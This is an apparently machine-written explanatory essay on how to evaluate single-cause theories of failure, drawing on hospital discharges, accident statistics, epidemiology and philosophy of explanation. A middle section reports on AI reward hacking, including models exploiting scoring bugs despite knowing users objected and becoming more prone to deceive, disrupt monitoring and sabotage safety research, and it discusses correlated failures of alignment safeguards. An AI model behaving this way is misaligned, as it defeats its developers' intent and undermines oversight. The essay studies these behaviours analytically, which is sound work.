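# How to judge sweeping single-cause theories of technological and AI failure

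## What single-cause theories of failure claim

A single-cause theory of failure attributes failures in many fields to one factor or process. Economists, sociologists, engineers and AI researchers have all proposed such theories. Goodhart's law and the theory of normal accidents are among the best known. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. According to the theory of normal accidents, complex and tightly linked systems will sometimes break down whatever their operators do. According to other theories, competition drives firms and states into harms that none of them wants, or advanced AI systems will pursue goals nobody chose. People can easily apply such theories to new fields. Goodhart's law, for example, began in monetary policy and now appears in writing on schools, hospitals and machine learning. These theories also matter in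 practice, because anyone who accepts one has a reason to fund one kind of remedy and neglect the rest.

### One failure, four explanations

In a hypothetical example, a hospital installs software that plans bed use and proposes a discharge date for every patient. Managers judge the software by the average length of stay, which falls. Over the winter, though, the software proposes dates that are too early for several elderly heart patients. Doctors approve the dates, and some of the patients come back within two weeks in worse condition.

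Real hospitals are close to this. *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence*, a study of nearly 1.5 million hospitalisations, notes that hospitals, payers and regulators have concentrated on shortening stays "with uncertain benefit". *Development and external validation of the NEO-READY model* describes a program that estimates daily how likely a premature infant is to go home within five days.

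Four investigators might explain the invented failure in a sentence each:

- The managers rewarded short stays, and a short stay is a bad proxy for a recovered patient.
- The software, the bed register, the pharmacy and the ward rota had become so complex together that nobody could foresee what they would do.
- The hospital was competing for funds with its neighbours and could not afford to keep patients longer than they did.
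- The doctors made an error: they signed the discharge lists without reading the charts.

These explanations call for different repairs (a new measure, simpler software, a change in funding, better training), and more than one can be true. Competition, for example, may be why the managers chose that measure. But each explanation sounds complete, so a hospital board that heard only one would probably not look for others.

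Each theory can also draw on research. People who blame human error can cite automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A tired doctor with forty discharge dates to approve is in much the same position.

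The proxy explanation needs more support than it seems to, even though it looks the most obvious of the four. *Evaluation of the association of length of stay in hospital and outcomes* covers 32,270 discharges from one centre in Britain's National Health Service. Patients in the shortest-staying third, who left in under 1.2 days, had fewer readmissions within 28 days than expected. Those in the longest-staying third had about 2.3 times the middle third's odds of one readmission, even after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. These results don't show that the invented software is safe. Doctors usually send people home quickly because they are well, whereas software that pushes the average stay down may also send home people who are not. In that case, the harm comes from the pressure to lower the measure, a step that the one-sentence version of the explanation leaves out.

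### Three meanings of "one cause"

Suppose someone says that early discharges in hospitals, exam coaching in schools and hidden losses in banks all have one cause. They could mean that a single event caused all three, that the same kind of process took place separately in each, or only that one abstract description fits them all.

The most literal reading of "single cause" is a shared event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers, a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together, which suggests a common source. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the idea precise in 1956. Two events A and B are positively correlated when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Reichenbach's principle is that, if neither causes the other, an earlier event C makes each of them more likely and accounts for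 the correlation. The correlation disappears once we hold C fixed: P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and likewise for the cases without C.

For example, suppose two hospitals share a software supplier that sends out an update on one day in ten. On those days each hospital has an 80% chance of a wave of early discharges, and on all other days a 2% chance. Each hospital then has a wave on just under 10% of days. Two unconnected hospitals with that rate would both have a wave on about 1% of days, but these two both have one on more than 6%. On update days alone, both have a wave 64% of the time, which is the 80% of 80% we would expect if their waves were independent.

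The pattern is good evidence but not proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that some common causes do not meet these conditions and that some things that meet them are not common causes. Two quantities that both happen to rise for a decade will also correlate, even without a common cause. A claim of shared cause in this sense therefore also needs evidence linking the event to each failure, such as the supplier's update logs.

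The same process can cause failures in cases that have no link to each other, such as a hospital ward in Leeds and a classroom in Texas. The failures need not happen at the same time. A theory that claims such a process must state its steps beforehand, and the same steps must occur in the same order in each case. Proxy failure, for example, means that a measure drifts away from the goal it stands for once someone rewards or selects for it. The steps might be that someone picks a measure and attaches a reward to it, people or programs find an easier way to raise it, and the measure stops tracking the goal. An investigator then has to find those steps in each case and show that changing the same step changes the result. If a hospital stops rewarding short stays and early discharges continue, proxy failure was not causing them.

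The weakest claim is that the cases share a form. Bacteria in a dish and savings at compound interest follow the same equation for a while, so the same formula gives the doubling time for both, but they grow for different reasons. A case shows *structural correspondence* with a theory when it has the shape the theory describes, whether or not the theory's cause is at work in it. To show this, a writer has to match each term of the description to some part of the case and show that the relations between the terms hold there. This is demanding when the description is an equation, but hardly demanding at all when it is a phrase such as "the system pursued the wrong thing", which fits nearly any failure. Writers on failure often establish a shared form and then recommend a remedy that only a recurring process would justify.

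### Explaining, predicting and organising

A theory can explain past cases, predict new ones, or organise cases so that people can remember them and act on them. A theory that does one of these well does not necessarily do the others well.

NEO-READY predicts without explaining much. It uses 13 predictors and scored 0.90 on a standard scale of discrimination in a later group of 201 infants. This means that, given one infant who went home within five days and one who did not, the model assigns the first the higher probability about nine times out of ten. A nurse can plan with the model's prediction without knowing why a particular infant is ready. Conversely, an inquiry may explain thoroughly why the invented hospital failed last winter without showing which hospital will fail next.

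The most modest use of a single-cause theory is to organise the search for problems, and people tend to undervalue it. A safety officer who asks of every new target "how could someone hit this without helping a patient?" will catch some targets that are bad proxies for patient care, which is useful even if bad proxies cause few disasters. The right test of the question is whether staff who use it find more problems than staff who do not. Even if they do, that isn't evidence that bad proxies cause most failures.

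### Weighing one explanation against another

To choose between explanations, we need evidence that is more probable if one is true than if another is. We measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under a rival.

Suppose the hospital's records show that early discharges cluster in the last three days of each month, just before managers report the average stay. If pressure to lower that average caused the failure, such clustering is fairly likely, say 60%. If careless doctors caused it, there is little reason for discharges to cluster then, so say 10%. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, in favour of the proxy explanation. How probable that explanation is also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking carelessness three times as likely should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 3 by 6, which gives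 2 to 1 for the proxy explanation.

The fact that patients came back sick is about equally probable on either account, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the fact doesn't help us choose between them. Yet this fact is what makes each one-sentence explanation sound so convincing. The complexity explanation also doesn't specify which interactions went wrong. Until someone does, we can't estimate how probable bunching at the end of the month would be if complexity was to blame, so the bunching can't count for or against that explanation.

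Statisticians disagree about how much such ratios can show. Likelihoodists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes them, hold that statisticians should only ask whether evidence supports one hypothesis more than another, and only where the likelihoods are objective. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) objects that such a comparison does not tell us whether we have evidence for or against either hypothesis. Richard Royall, the statistician whose view it criticizes, accepts that observations cannot be validly interpreted as evidence about a single hypothesis taken alone. The objection has some force in the hospital case. The evidence may favor the proxy explanation over carelessness by 6 to 1 and still strongly favor an explanation nobody has thought of over both, such as a reporting rule that shifts recorded discharges to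 the end of the month. The ratio is still the right tool for choosing among the explanations already proposed, but it is a poor guide to whether any are missing.

### Training, reward hacking and misalignment

Much of the recent argument about single causes concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them in stages. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes pre-training as a stage in which a model processes some data to predict other data. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next piece of a text. After errors, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make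 high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The score may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks each answer, for instance by running tests on computer code. *Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system earns a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Misalignment* is a broader term for a system acting on aims that its developers or users did not intend.

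*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes some early cases. In a simulated race, a boat circled to collect power-ups and never finished the course. A digital claw that was supposed to grasp a ball hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the human scoring it. More recent cases are harder to explain as accidents. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they showed awareness that users did not want this. In a METR comparison that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended. If the models had misunderstood the task, a plain request should have lowered the rate, so these results are evidence against misunderstanding.

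"One cause" also has more than one meaning in the case of ChatGPT's goblins. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's summary of the company's account, OpenAI had built a reward to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, that reward happened to favour outputs that mentioned such creatures, and the company then used some of those outputs to train further models. This is close to a shared event, since one reward led to the same oddity in several models. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) introduces the story with the remark that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives".

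It is less clear that reward hacking is a single recurring process. Rogero holds that it can occur wherever one measure is a proxy for another, and counts as an example a program that learned to spot pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from. The program did much worse on unfamiliar scans. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a goal that is an imperfect proxy from a wrong lesson drawn from the training data. Its example of a wrong lesson is an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. The pneumonia program looks more like the coin case than the boat race. The boat's score was wrong from the start, so a better score would have helped. The pneumonia program was already rewarded for correct diagnoses, but its training scans happened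 to allow a shortcut, which more varied scans would have helped to prevent.

### Reasons to look for one cause, and reasons for suspicion

People who look for a single cause have good precedents. Newton's law of gravitation explains falling stones, the tides and the orbits of the planets, which had seemed to be separate subjects. Syphilis can cause a rash, a damaged aorta or, decades after infection, dementia. Doctors long disputed the cause of the dementia, until in 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of the dementia. These different symptoms came from the same infection, which doctors could later treat with penicillin alone.

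Something similar may hold in AI. Rogero reports Anthropic's finding that models which learned to reward hack also became much more prone to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose at about the point where models began to reward hack, while runs that never learned to do so showed no such rise. If one habit produces several kinds of bad behaviour, a developer who treats them one by one is wasting effort.

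Medicine also provides the standard warning about single-cause theories. For many centuries, European physicians attributed illness to an imbalance among four bodily fluids. They could explain any symptom as too much of one fluid or too little of another, but treatments based on the theory cured very few patients. It is easy to build a theory this broad, and easier still if the theorist collects the failures that fit and never counts the cases where bad proxies, complex systems or fierce competition did no harm.

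*Shallow Beliefs* also reports evidence that supports the sceptic. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models' misalignment scores stayed very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. So whether hacking led to wider misbehaviour depended heavily on the context in which the models learned it. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models reward hack more often, with some benchmarks showing one trend and one showing the opposite.

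The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) attributes reward hacking to the difficulty of specifying a reward that captures the true objective, and holds that optimisation will "eventually" exploit any proxy. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A defender of the survey's view can answer that developers have fixed the proxies they knew about and that stronger optimisation will exploit the others. A sceptic can object that "eventually" doesn't specify when this should happen.

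## What it means to call something the cause of a failure

The four investigators in the hospital example named four different causes, yet all of them could have been right about the facts. The managers rewarded short stays, the software proposed the dates, and the doctors signed the lists. If any one of these had been different, the heart patients would probably have stayed in the hospital. Anyone who calls one of them "the cause" is choosing from several conditions that together produced the harm. So before we can judge a claim such as "human error causes 94% of crashes", we need to know what the other conditions were and how someone chose among them.

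### Causes as parts of a set

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the best-known philosophical account of such sets. It starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned if there had been no inflammable material nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot. But the short circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the last two would not have started a fire without the first. Mackie calls the short circuit an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

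Let A be the short circuit, X the other conditions it needed, and Y all the other combinations that would have started a fire. The house catches fire if and only if (A and X) or Y. A is an INUS condition when neither A nor X is enough alone. According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused this particular fire usually also implies that A occurred, that X was present and that none of the combinations in Y was present. Anyone who disputes the experts' finding has to challenge one of these claims, for example by showing that someone had also knocked over the stove.

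Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, use a very similar model, which *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces back to Mackie. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and a *component cause* as any member of that set. In one of their examples, a head injury permanently damages a person's balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the shoes and the lack of a handrail may all be component causes. Hardly anyone would call the missing handrail the cause of the broken hip, even though a handrail would have prevented it.

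We can therefore often prevent a failure without knowing all its causes, since removing any one component breaks the set. The strength of a cause also varies from place to place because, as Rothman and Greenland point out, the measured effect of a component depends on how common the other components in its set are. Equally careless workers will have many accidents in a factory full of unguarded machines and few in a factory where every machine has a guard. Whether carelessness causes most accidents therefore depends partly on the machines.

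### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Suppose a factory has 100 accidents in a year, and each required both an operator's slip and a design flaw in a machine. Preventing either the slips or the flaws would have prevented every accident, so each factor accounts for 100% of them. The shares add up to 200% because each accident counts towards both.

A mixture is more common. Say 60 of the 100 accidents needed both a slip and a flaw, 30 needed a slip but no flaw, and 10 needed a flaw but no slip. Slips then account for 90% of the accidents and flaws for 70%. A manager who hears only the first figure may conclude that better machines could prevent at most 10% of accidents, when they would prevent 70%.

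Rothman and Greenland give a similar example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, there is 1 case per 100,000 people among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67% of the same cases.

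Experts have made the manager's mistake too. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, though the 40% may have been too high for other reasons. Krieger's *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (2017) describes a famous table of the causes of cancer that Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. Their best estimates added up to 97%, and many readers took them for shares of a whole. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more".

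Some categories are so broad that they play a part in every case by definition. Rothman and Greenland note that if "environment" covers everything that is not genetic, it plays a part in every case of every disease. "Human error" is similarly broad once it includes the errors of designers, managers and regulators, because people design and run every machine. Finding such a factor behind every failure shows only how broadly the category was defined.

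### How people choose "the" cause

Fires need oxygen, but investigators don't list it as the cause of a house fire, because it was also there when the house did not burn. People tend to call the abnormal condition the cause. What counts as abnormal depends on the set of cases they compare, which Mackie calls the *causal field*. For example, the virus is a good answer to why human beings catch influenza, but it doesn't explain why only some of the people exposed to it get sick.

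Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers who would disagree for this reason. Some strains of fowl develop yellow legs, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will call the trait genetic, since only one strain shows it. A farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will attribute it to diet, and both will be right about which factor varies on their own farm.

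This gives defenders of single-cause theories a good argument. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, whom Krieger quotes, observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, our studies would lead us to think that lung cancer was a genetic disease. A cause is hardest to identify when it is present everywhere. Someone who blames competition for most technological harm can therefore argue that we overlook it because every firm faces it. That is a fair answer to a critic who finds no correlation between competition and harm, but it is not evidence for the theory. Doctors could establish the effect of tobacco because many people did not smoke, and a theorist of competition likewise needs cases in which competition is weak or absent.

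People also prefer causes that they can control. Peto wrote in 1985 that cancer comes from nature, nurture and luck, and that only nurture, meaning external factors, was of practical importance. This is a sensible way to decide what to study, but it is a choice about where to act, and it would change if we could control different things. Similarly, Rothman and Greenland observe that people treat a light switch as the sole cause of the light because it is usually the last component to act, and forget about the wiring and the bulb until one of them fails.

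Blame also affects which condition people call the cause. H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company who became one of the most influential writers on industrial safety, gave an early talk to insurance statisticians in which he described a worker who is hurt after removing the guard from a lathe's gears, against instructions. Insurers would code the accident under lathes and gears. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich objects that the true cause is "disregard of instruction". His motive was practical, since an engineer cannot learn why people get hurt from a list of machine parts. But he chose the condition that broke a rule and did not ask why the worker had removed the guard. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes a critic of Heinrich named Main, who points out that a worker may have to defeat a safety lock just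 to clear a machine. In such a case, a better machine would prevent the injury just as well as following the rule would.

### Root causes and where to stop

Root cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing an accident back from its trigger to deeper causes, often by asking "why?" about five times. It is meant to keep investigators from stopping at the person nearest to the accident. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, quoted in *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011), complained that many inquiries find a technical fault, connect it to some "operator error" and go no further. The organisation then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and wrongly believes the problem is solved.

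Manuele also describes a death from toxic gas. An auditor advised a company to replace a worn-out gas alarm, but managers refused and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Workers were supposed to test for gas before entering the area, but supervisors let them skip the test. Then the alarm failed, gas built up, and a worker who had not tested for it went in and died.

Asking why the worker skipped the test leads to the supervisors, while asking why the alarm failed leads to the maintenance cuts. Because the chain branches, the analyst has to choose which branch to follow before they can pick out one root. Manuele puts the company's culture first and calls the worker's omission a mere contributing factor. But on Mackie's account both are parts of the same sufficient set, and a gas test would also have saved the worker's life. Somebody who thinks that competition causes most harm can go past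 the managers, ask why they wanted to save money, and find competition one step further back. An analyst who may ask "why?" as often as they like will usually arrive at the cause they already believed in.

Defenders of the method can answer that every inquiry has to stop somewhere, and that some stopping places are more useful than others. This seems right. The best reason to put the maintenance cuts ahead of the skipped test is that reversing the cuts would probably prevent accidents in other parts of the plant that better training would not. Later accident records could confirm or refute this prediction.

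Other investigators no longer look for a single root cause. BP's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion lists mechanical failures, human judgments and engineering design among other factors. It concludes that no single action caused the disaster, which is roughly what the theory of normal accidents would predict. BP also had an obvious interest in spreading responsibility. A list of contributing factors is useful only if it shows which changes would have prevented the explosion.

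### Human error: 88% and 94%

Heinrich's most famous claim, published in 1931, is that unsafe acts by people cause 88% of industrial accidents. He attributed another 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions and called the last 2% unpreventable. The figures came from his study of 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. Manuele reports that nobody has been able to find the underlying data and that records of this kind rarely contain much about causes.

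A bigger problem is that Heinrich assigned every accident either to a person or to a machine, and "in no case were both personal and mechanical causes charged". This rule forces the shares to add up to 100%. Officials in Pennsylvania allowed an injury to have both kinds of cause. In almost 80,000 work injuries from 1960, they found an unsafe condition behind 98.4% of the nonfatal manufacturing cases and an unsafe act behind 98.2% of the nonfatal cases. These figures are very close to what we would see in the factory where every accident needs both a slip and a flaw.

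Some later work defends Heinrich. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a close reading of the 1941 edition of his book, points out that the 88% refers only to direct causes. In the same book, Heinrich holds management responsible for safety and argues that preventive measures on machines are more effective, even though machines don't make mistakes. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, finds that recent critics often attribute claims to Heinrich that a proper study of his work does not support. But readers who concentrated on the workers had some reason to, because Heinrich also wrote that "man failure is the heart of the problem" and that methods of control should be directed at it.

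Manuele argues that Heinrich's 88% figure misdirected safety work for decades, because retraining a worker is easier than repairing a system. He then endorses a rule from the quality expert W. Edwards Deming that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker. Deming's rule may well lead to better decisions, but it repeats Heinrich's mistake in the opposite direction, since its shares also add up to 100%.

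The American figure of 94% for road crashes has a similar history, although NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, presented it more carefully. For a survey, its researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) assigns the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown. The researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail. A crash in which a driver looked the wrong way at a badly designed junction would probably count among the 94%. NHTSA explains that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and tells readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

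Many people did so anyway. A member of the public, arguing against vehicle inspections, told Maine's legislature that drivers cause 94% of accidents. The figure was especially popular with promoters of driverless cars. In a history of the American car, Dan Albert quotes Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, introducing regulations meant to encourage such cars by saying that 94% of accidents "involve driver error". That wording is defensible, but Albert adds that Chao went further in an NHTSA publication on automated driving. NHTSA was also careless on its own website, where a section on automated vehicles stated that 94% of serious crashes "are due to human error", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the federal board that investigates transport accidents, called the agency's use of the figure dangerous.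 Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reports that NHTSA removed it from its materials soon afterwards.

Promoters of driverless cars can reply that their conclusion still holds after the correction. If a driver's slip was a component of 94% of crashes, then a car that never slips would have prevented them, however bad the roads were. That logic is sound, but the software takes the driver's place at the end of the chain and can make its own errors, and we can't infer from the 94% how many. To find out, we have to compare crashes per mile for driverless cars and human drivers on similar roads. The 94% figure also doesn't help us choose between better drivers and better roads. Even if bad road design were a component of nearly every crash, the driver would still have been the last to fail in most of them, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

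### Accident-prone workers

A narrower theory of human error is that particular people cause most accidents. In 1919 the statisticians Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods studied accidents among women in British munitions factories. They considered three possibilities: that chance alone determined who had accidents, that having one accident changed a woman's risk of another, or that some women were more liable to accidents from the start. The third fitted the records best. Other writers turned this result into a theory of accident proneness, which holds that a few people have a lasting tendency to have accidents and that employers could prevent most accidents by keeping those people away from machines.

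Chance alone can give a small group of workers a large share of the accidents, which was the usual evidence for the theory. Suppose 1,000 equally accident-prone workers do equally dangerous work and have 500 accidents in a year, an average of 0.5 each. If the accidents are independent, the probability that a given worker has exactly k of them follows the Poisson formula, e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k / k!. About 607 workers will have no accident, 303 will have one and 90 will have two or more. Those 90 are 9% of the workers, but they have the remaining 500 − 303 = 197 accidents, about 39% of the total.

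If the employer replaced those 90 workers with 90 similar people, the expected number of accidents in the following year would still be 500. If the employer instead sent them on a safety course that taught them nothing, their accidents would still probably fall from 197 to about 45, because 90 average workers have 45 accidents a year. The course would seem to have prevented three quarters of their accidents.

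Greenwood and Woods compared their records with what chance would produce, so this objection does not apply to their result. But as evidence for accident proneness, their result has a different weakness, because workers' liability to accidents can also differ with their jobs. A woman at a dangerous machine will have more accidents than a woman at a safe one, whatever her character. An investigator could separate the effect of the worker from that of the job by moving workers between jobs and seeing whether the accidents follow the person or stay with the machine.

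The idea that a few inherently accident-prone people have most of the accidents is a "largely discredited hypothesis", according to *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021). A weaker claim remains plausible, which is that workers differ in experience, eyesight and tiredness, and that some of these differences last long enough to affect how often they have accidents. But a manager can address most of these differences without trying to identify accident-prone people.

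### Failures that share a source

Searching for a shared cause is still worthwhile. The strongest practical reason comes from engineering, where dangerous systems have several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

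Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one source that disables all three, such as a power cut. Each safeguard still fails 1% of the time, so testing any one of them would give the same result as before. But all three now fail together about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often as the plant's designers calculated. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*.

The power cut accounts for only 10% of the failures of any one safeguard, but for more than 99.9% of the occasions on which all three fail. An engineer who ranked causes by their share of ordinary breakdowns would put it near the bottom of the list. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same power supply would hardly help, since the joint failure rate would stay at about one in a thousand. Giving one of the three its own power supply would help a great deal. The power cut is a single cause in the literal sense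 that one event disables all three safeguards, and it matters because the design relied on them failing independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI alignment. Since no known alignment technique is reliable enough alone, many researchers and companies now plan to combine several. Dung and Mai show why correlation between failures matters with an example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

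Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The techniques include training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and debates between AI systems in front of a human judge. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, AI systems that collude, and tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. The cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. They attribute this largely to the standard way of training language models, which all these techniques rely on. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses are expensive or would make the systems less capable, so competing companies are unlikely to adopt them. Six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

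Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but for different reasons. For example, if a developer already has a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, adding another that fails on exactly the same occasions leaves the risk at 1%. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, but independently, cuts the risk to 0.1%.

Their table is a set of judgements drawn from the literature, and they describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". It records whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how often it would, which greatly affects the risk. Suppose a dangerous condition arises one time in ten. If three techniques each fail half the time when it does, independently of one another, all three fail together in one case in 80. If each fails only a tenth of the time, all three fail in one case in 10,000. Both sets of techniques would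 look the same in the table. Developers could narrow the range of estimates by producing the condition on purpose, for example by training a model to deceive, and counting how many techniques fail on the same model.

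## When one pattern for many cases explains them

Most single-cause theories of failure describe a pattern that many unconnected failures fit, such as "someone rewarded the wrong thing". Few identify a single event behind several failures, such as a power cut that disables three safeguards at once. Supporters of these theories regard fitting many cases to one pattern as an achievement in itself, and successes such as Newton's theory of gravitation give them some reason to. Philosophers call this *unification*, which means accounting for many facts with fewer independent assumptions. Since the 1970s they have tried to say exactly when unification amounts to an explanation.

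### Counting laws

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science explains by unifying. His main example was the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Before it, scientists had to accept three unconnected facts: gases roughly obey the Boyle-Charles law (which relates pressure, volume and temperature), they obey Graham's law (on how fast they spread), and they have the heat capacities they do. In the kinetic theory, all three follow from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Friedman concluded that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of phenomena we have to accept as given.

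It is hard to say what counts as one law. Anyone can join the Boyle-Charles law to Galileo's law with an "and" and call the result one law, but it explains nothing. Nor can we just reply that it is really two laws, because a logician can split any sentence into as many as they like. Roche and Sober's *Explanation = unification?* sets out Friedman's solution, which is to count only *independently acceptable* laws. One law is acceptable independently of another if we can have good enough grounds for accepting the first that are not good enough for accepting the second. Experiments on gases support the Boyle-Charles law without supporting Galileo's, so the joined law still counts as two. On Friedman's theory, one law explains a second if the first entails the second, the second is acceptable independently of the first, and the first reduces the number of independently acceptable laws we need.

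Philip Kitcher soon found a counterexample. Friedman's theory implies that two separately supported laws, joined together, can never explain anything. But physicists combine the Boyle-Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics to explain how a gas expands when no heat enters or leaves it.

Roche and Sober show how to repair the theory, though most philosophers took this objection to be fatal. They require every term in the premises to be needed for the conclusion. If we infer the Boyle-Charles law from the joined law about gases and falling bodies, the part about falling bodies isn't needed, since we could replace it with anything. The joined law therefore doesn't explain the Boyle-Charles law. The derivation of the expansion law needs both premises, so the two laws together can explain it.

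Roche and Sober's own objection is that whether we have separate grounds for a law depends on which experiments people have done. Suppose a broad law entails two narrower ones. A scientist with separate evidence for all three would have to say that the broad law explains the narrow ones, while a colleague with evidence only for the broad law would have to deny it. But explanation can't depend on evidence in this way, since the moon caused the tides long before anyone had evidence that it did. Friedman's defenders could count possible evidence instead of actual evidence, but then every general law would divide into narrower ones. For example, "all rewarded measures drift" would become "all rewarded measures in hospitals drift" and "all rewarded measures elsewhere drift", because someone could have enough evidence for either without having enough for the whole. No general law would then count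 as one law, and none would explain anything.

A theorist who claims to have replaced fifty separate explanations of failure with one theory may only have combined the fifty, so we can't take the claim on trust.

### Counting patterns

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed a different version of the idea, which counts patterns of argument instead of laws. He gave the fullest statement in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), which builds up a pattern in steps. A *schematic sentence* has letters in place of some words. For instance, "Organisms with two copies of the sickle-cell gene develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms with two copies of A develop P". *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter, here a gene variant's name for A and a trait's name for P. Several schematic sentences in order make up a schematic argument,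 and a *classification* records which of them are premises and how the others follow. The schematic argument, filling instructions and classification together form an *argument pattern*.

One of Kitcher's examples comes from Darwin, who explained many similarities between living things by common descent. In slightly simplified form, the pattern runs:

1. Groups G and H descend from a common ancestral species S.
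2. Almost all members of S had trait P.
3. P remained stable along the line from S to G.
4. P remained stable along the line from S to H.
5. Almost all offspring of two parents with P also have P.
6. Therefore, almost all members of G and of H have P.

The filling instructions allow only groups of organisms for G and H, a species for S and a trait for P. The argument works if we fill in humans, bats and a forelimb with one bone above the elbow and two below. It fails if we fill in bats, birds and wings, because the last common ancestor of bats and birds had no wings. Biologists have to explain that similarity another way.

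Kitcher calls a pattern more *stringent* when its conditions are harder to satisfy. One pattern is more stringent than another if its filling instructions allow fewer substitutions, or if it spells out steps that the other leaves open. A set of patterns unifies our beliefs better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns and has more stringent ones. Kitcher gives no general rule for trading these off. An argument counts as an acceptable explanation if it belongs to the set that best unifies what scientists accept at the time.

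This theory is meant to account even for what causes what. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains anything. Kitcher's reason is that we already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose us many, because plenty of objects cast no shadow.

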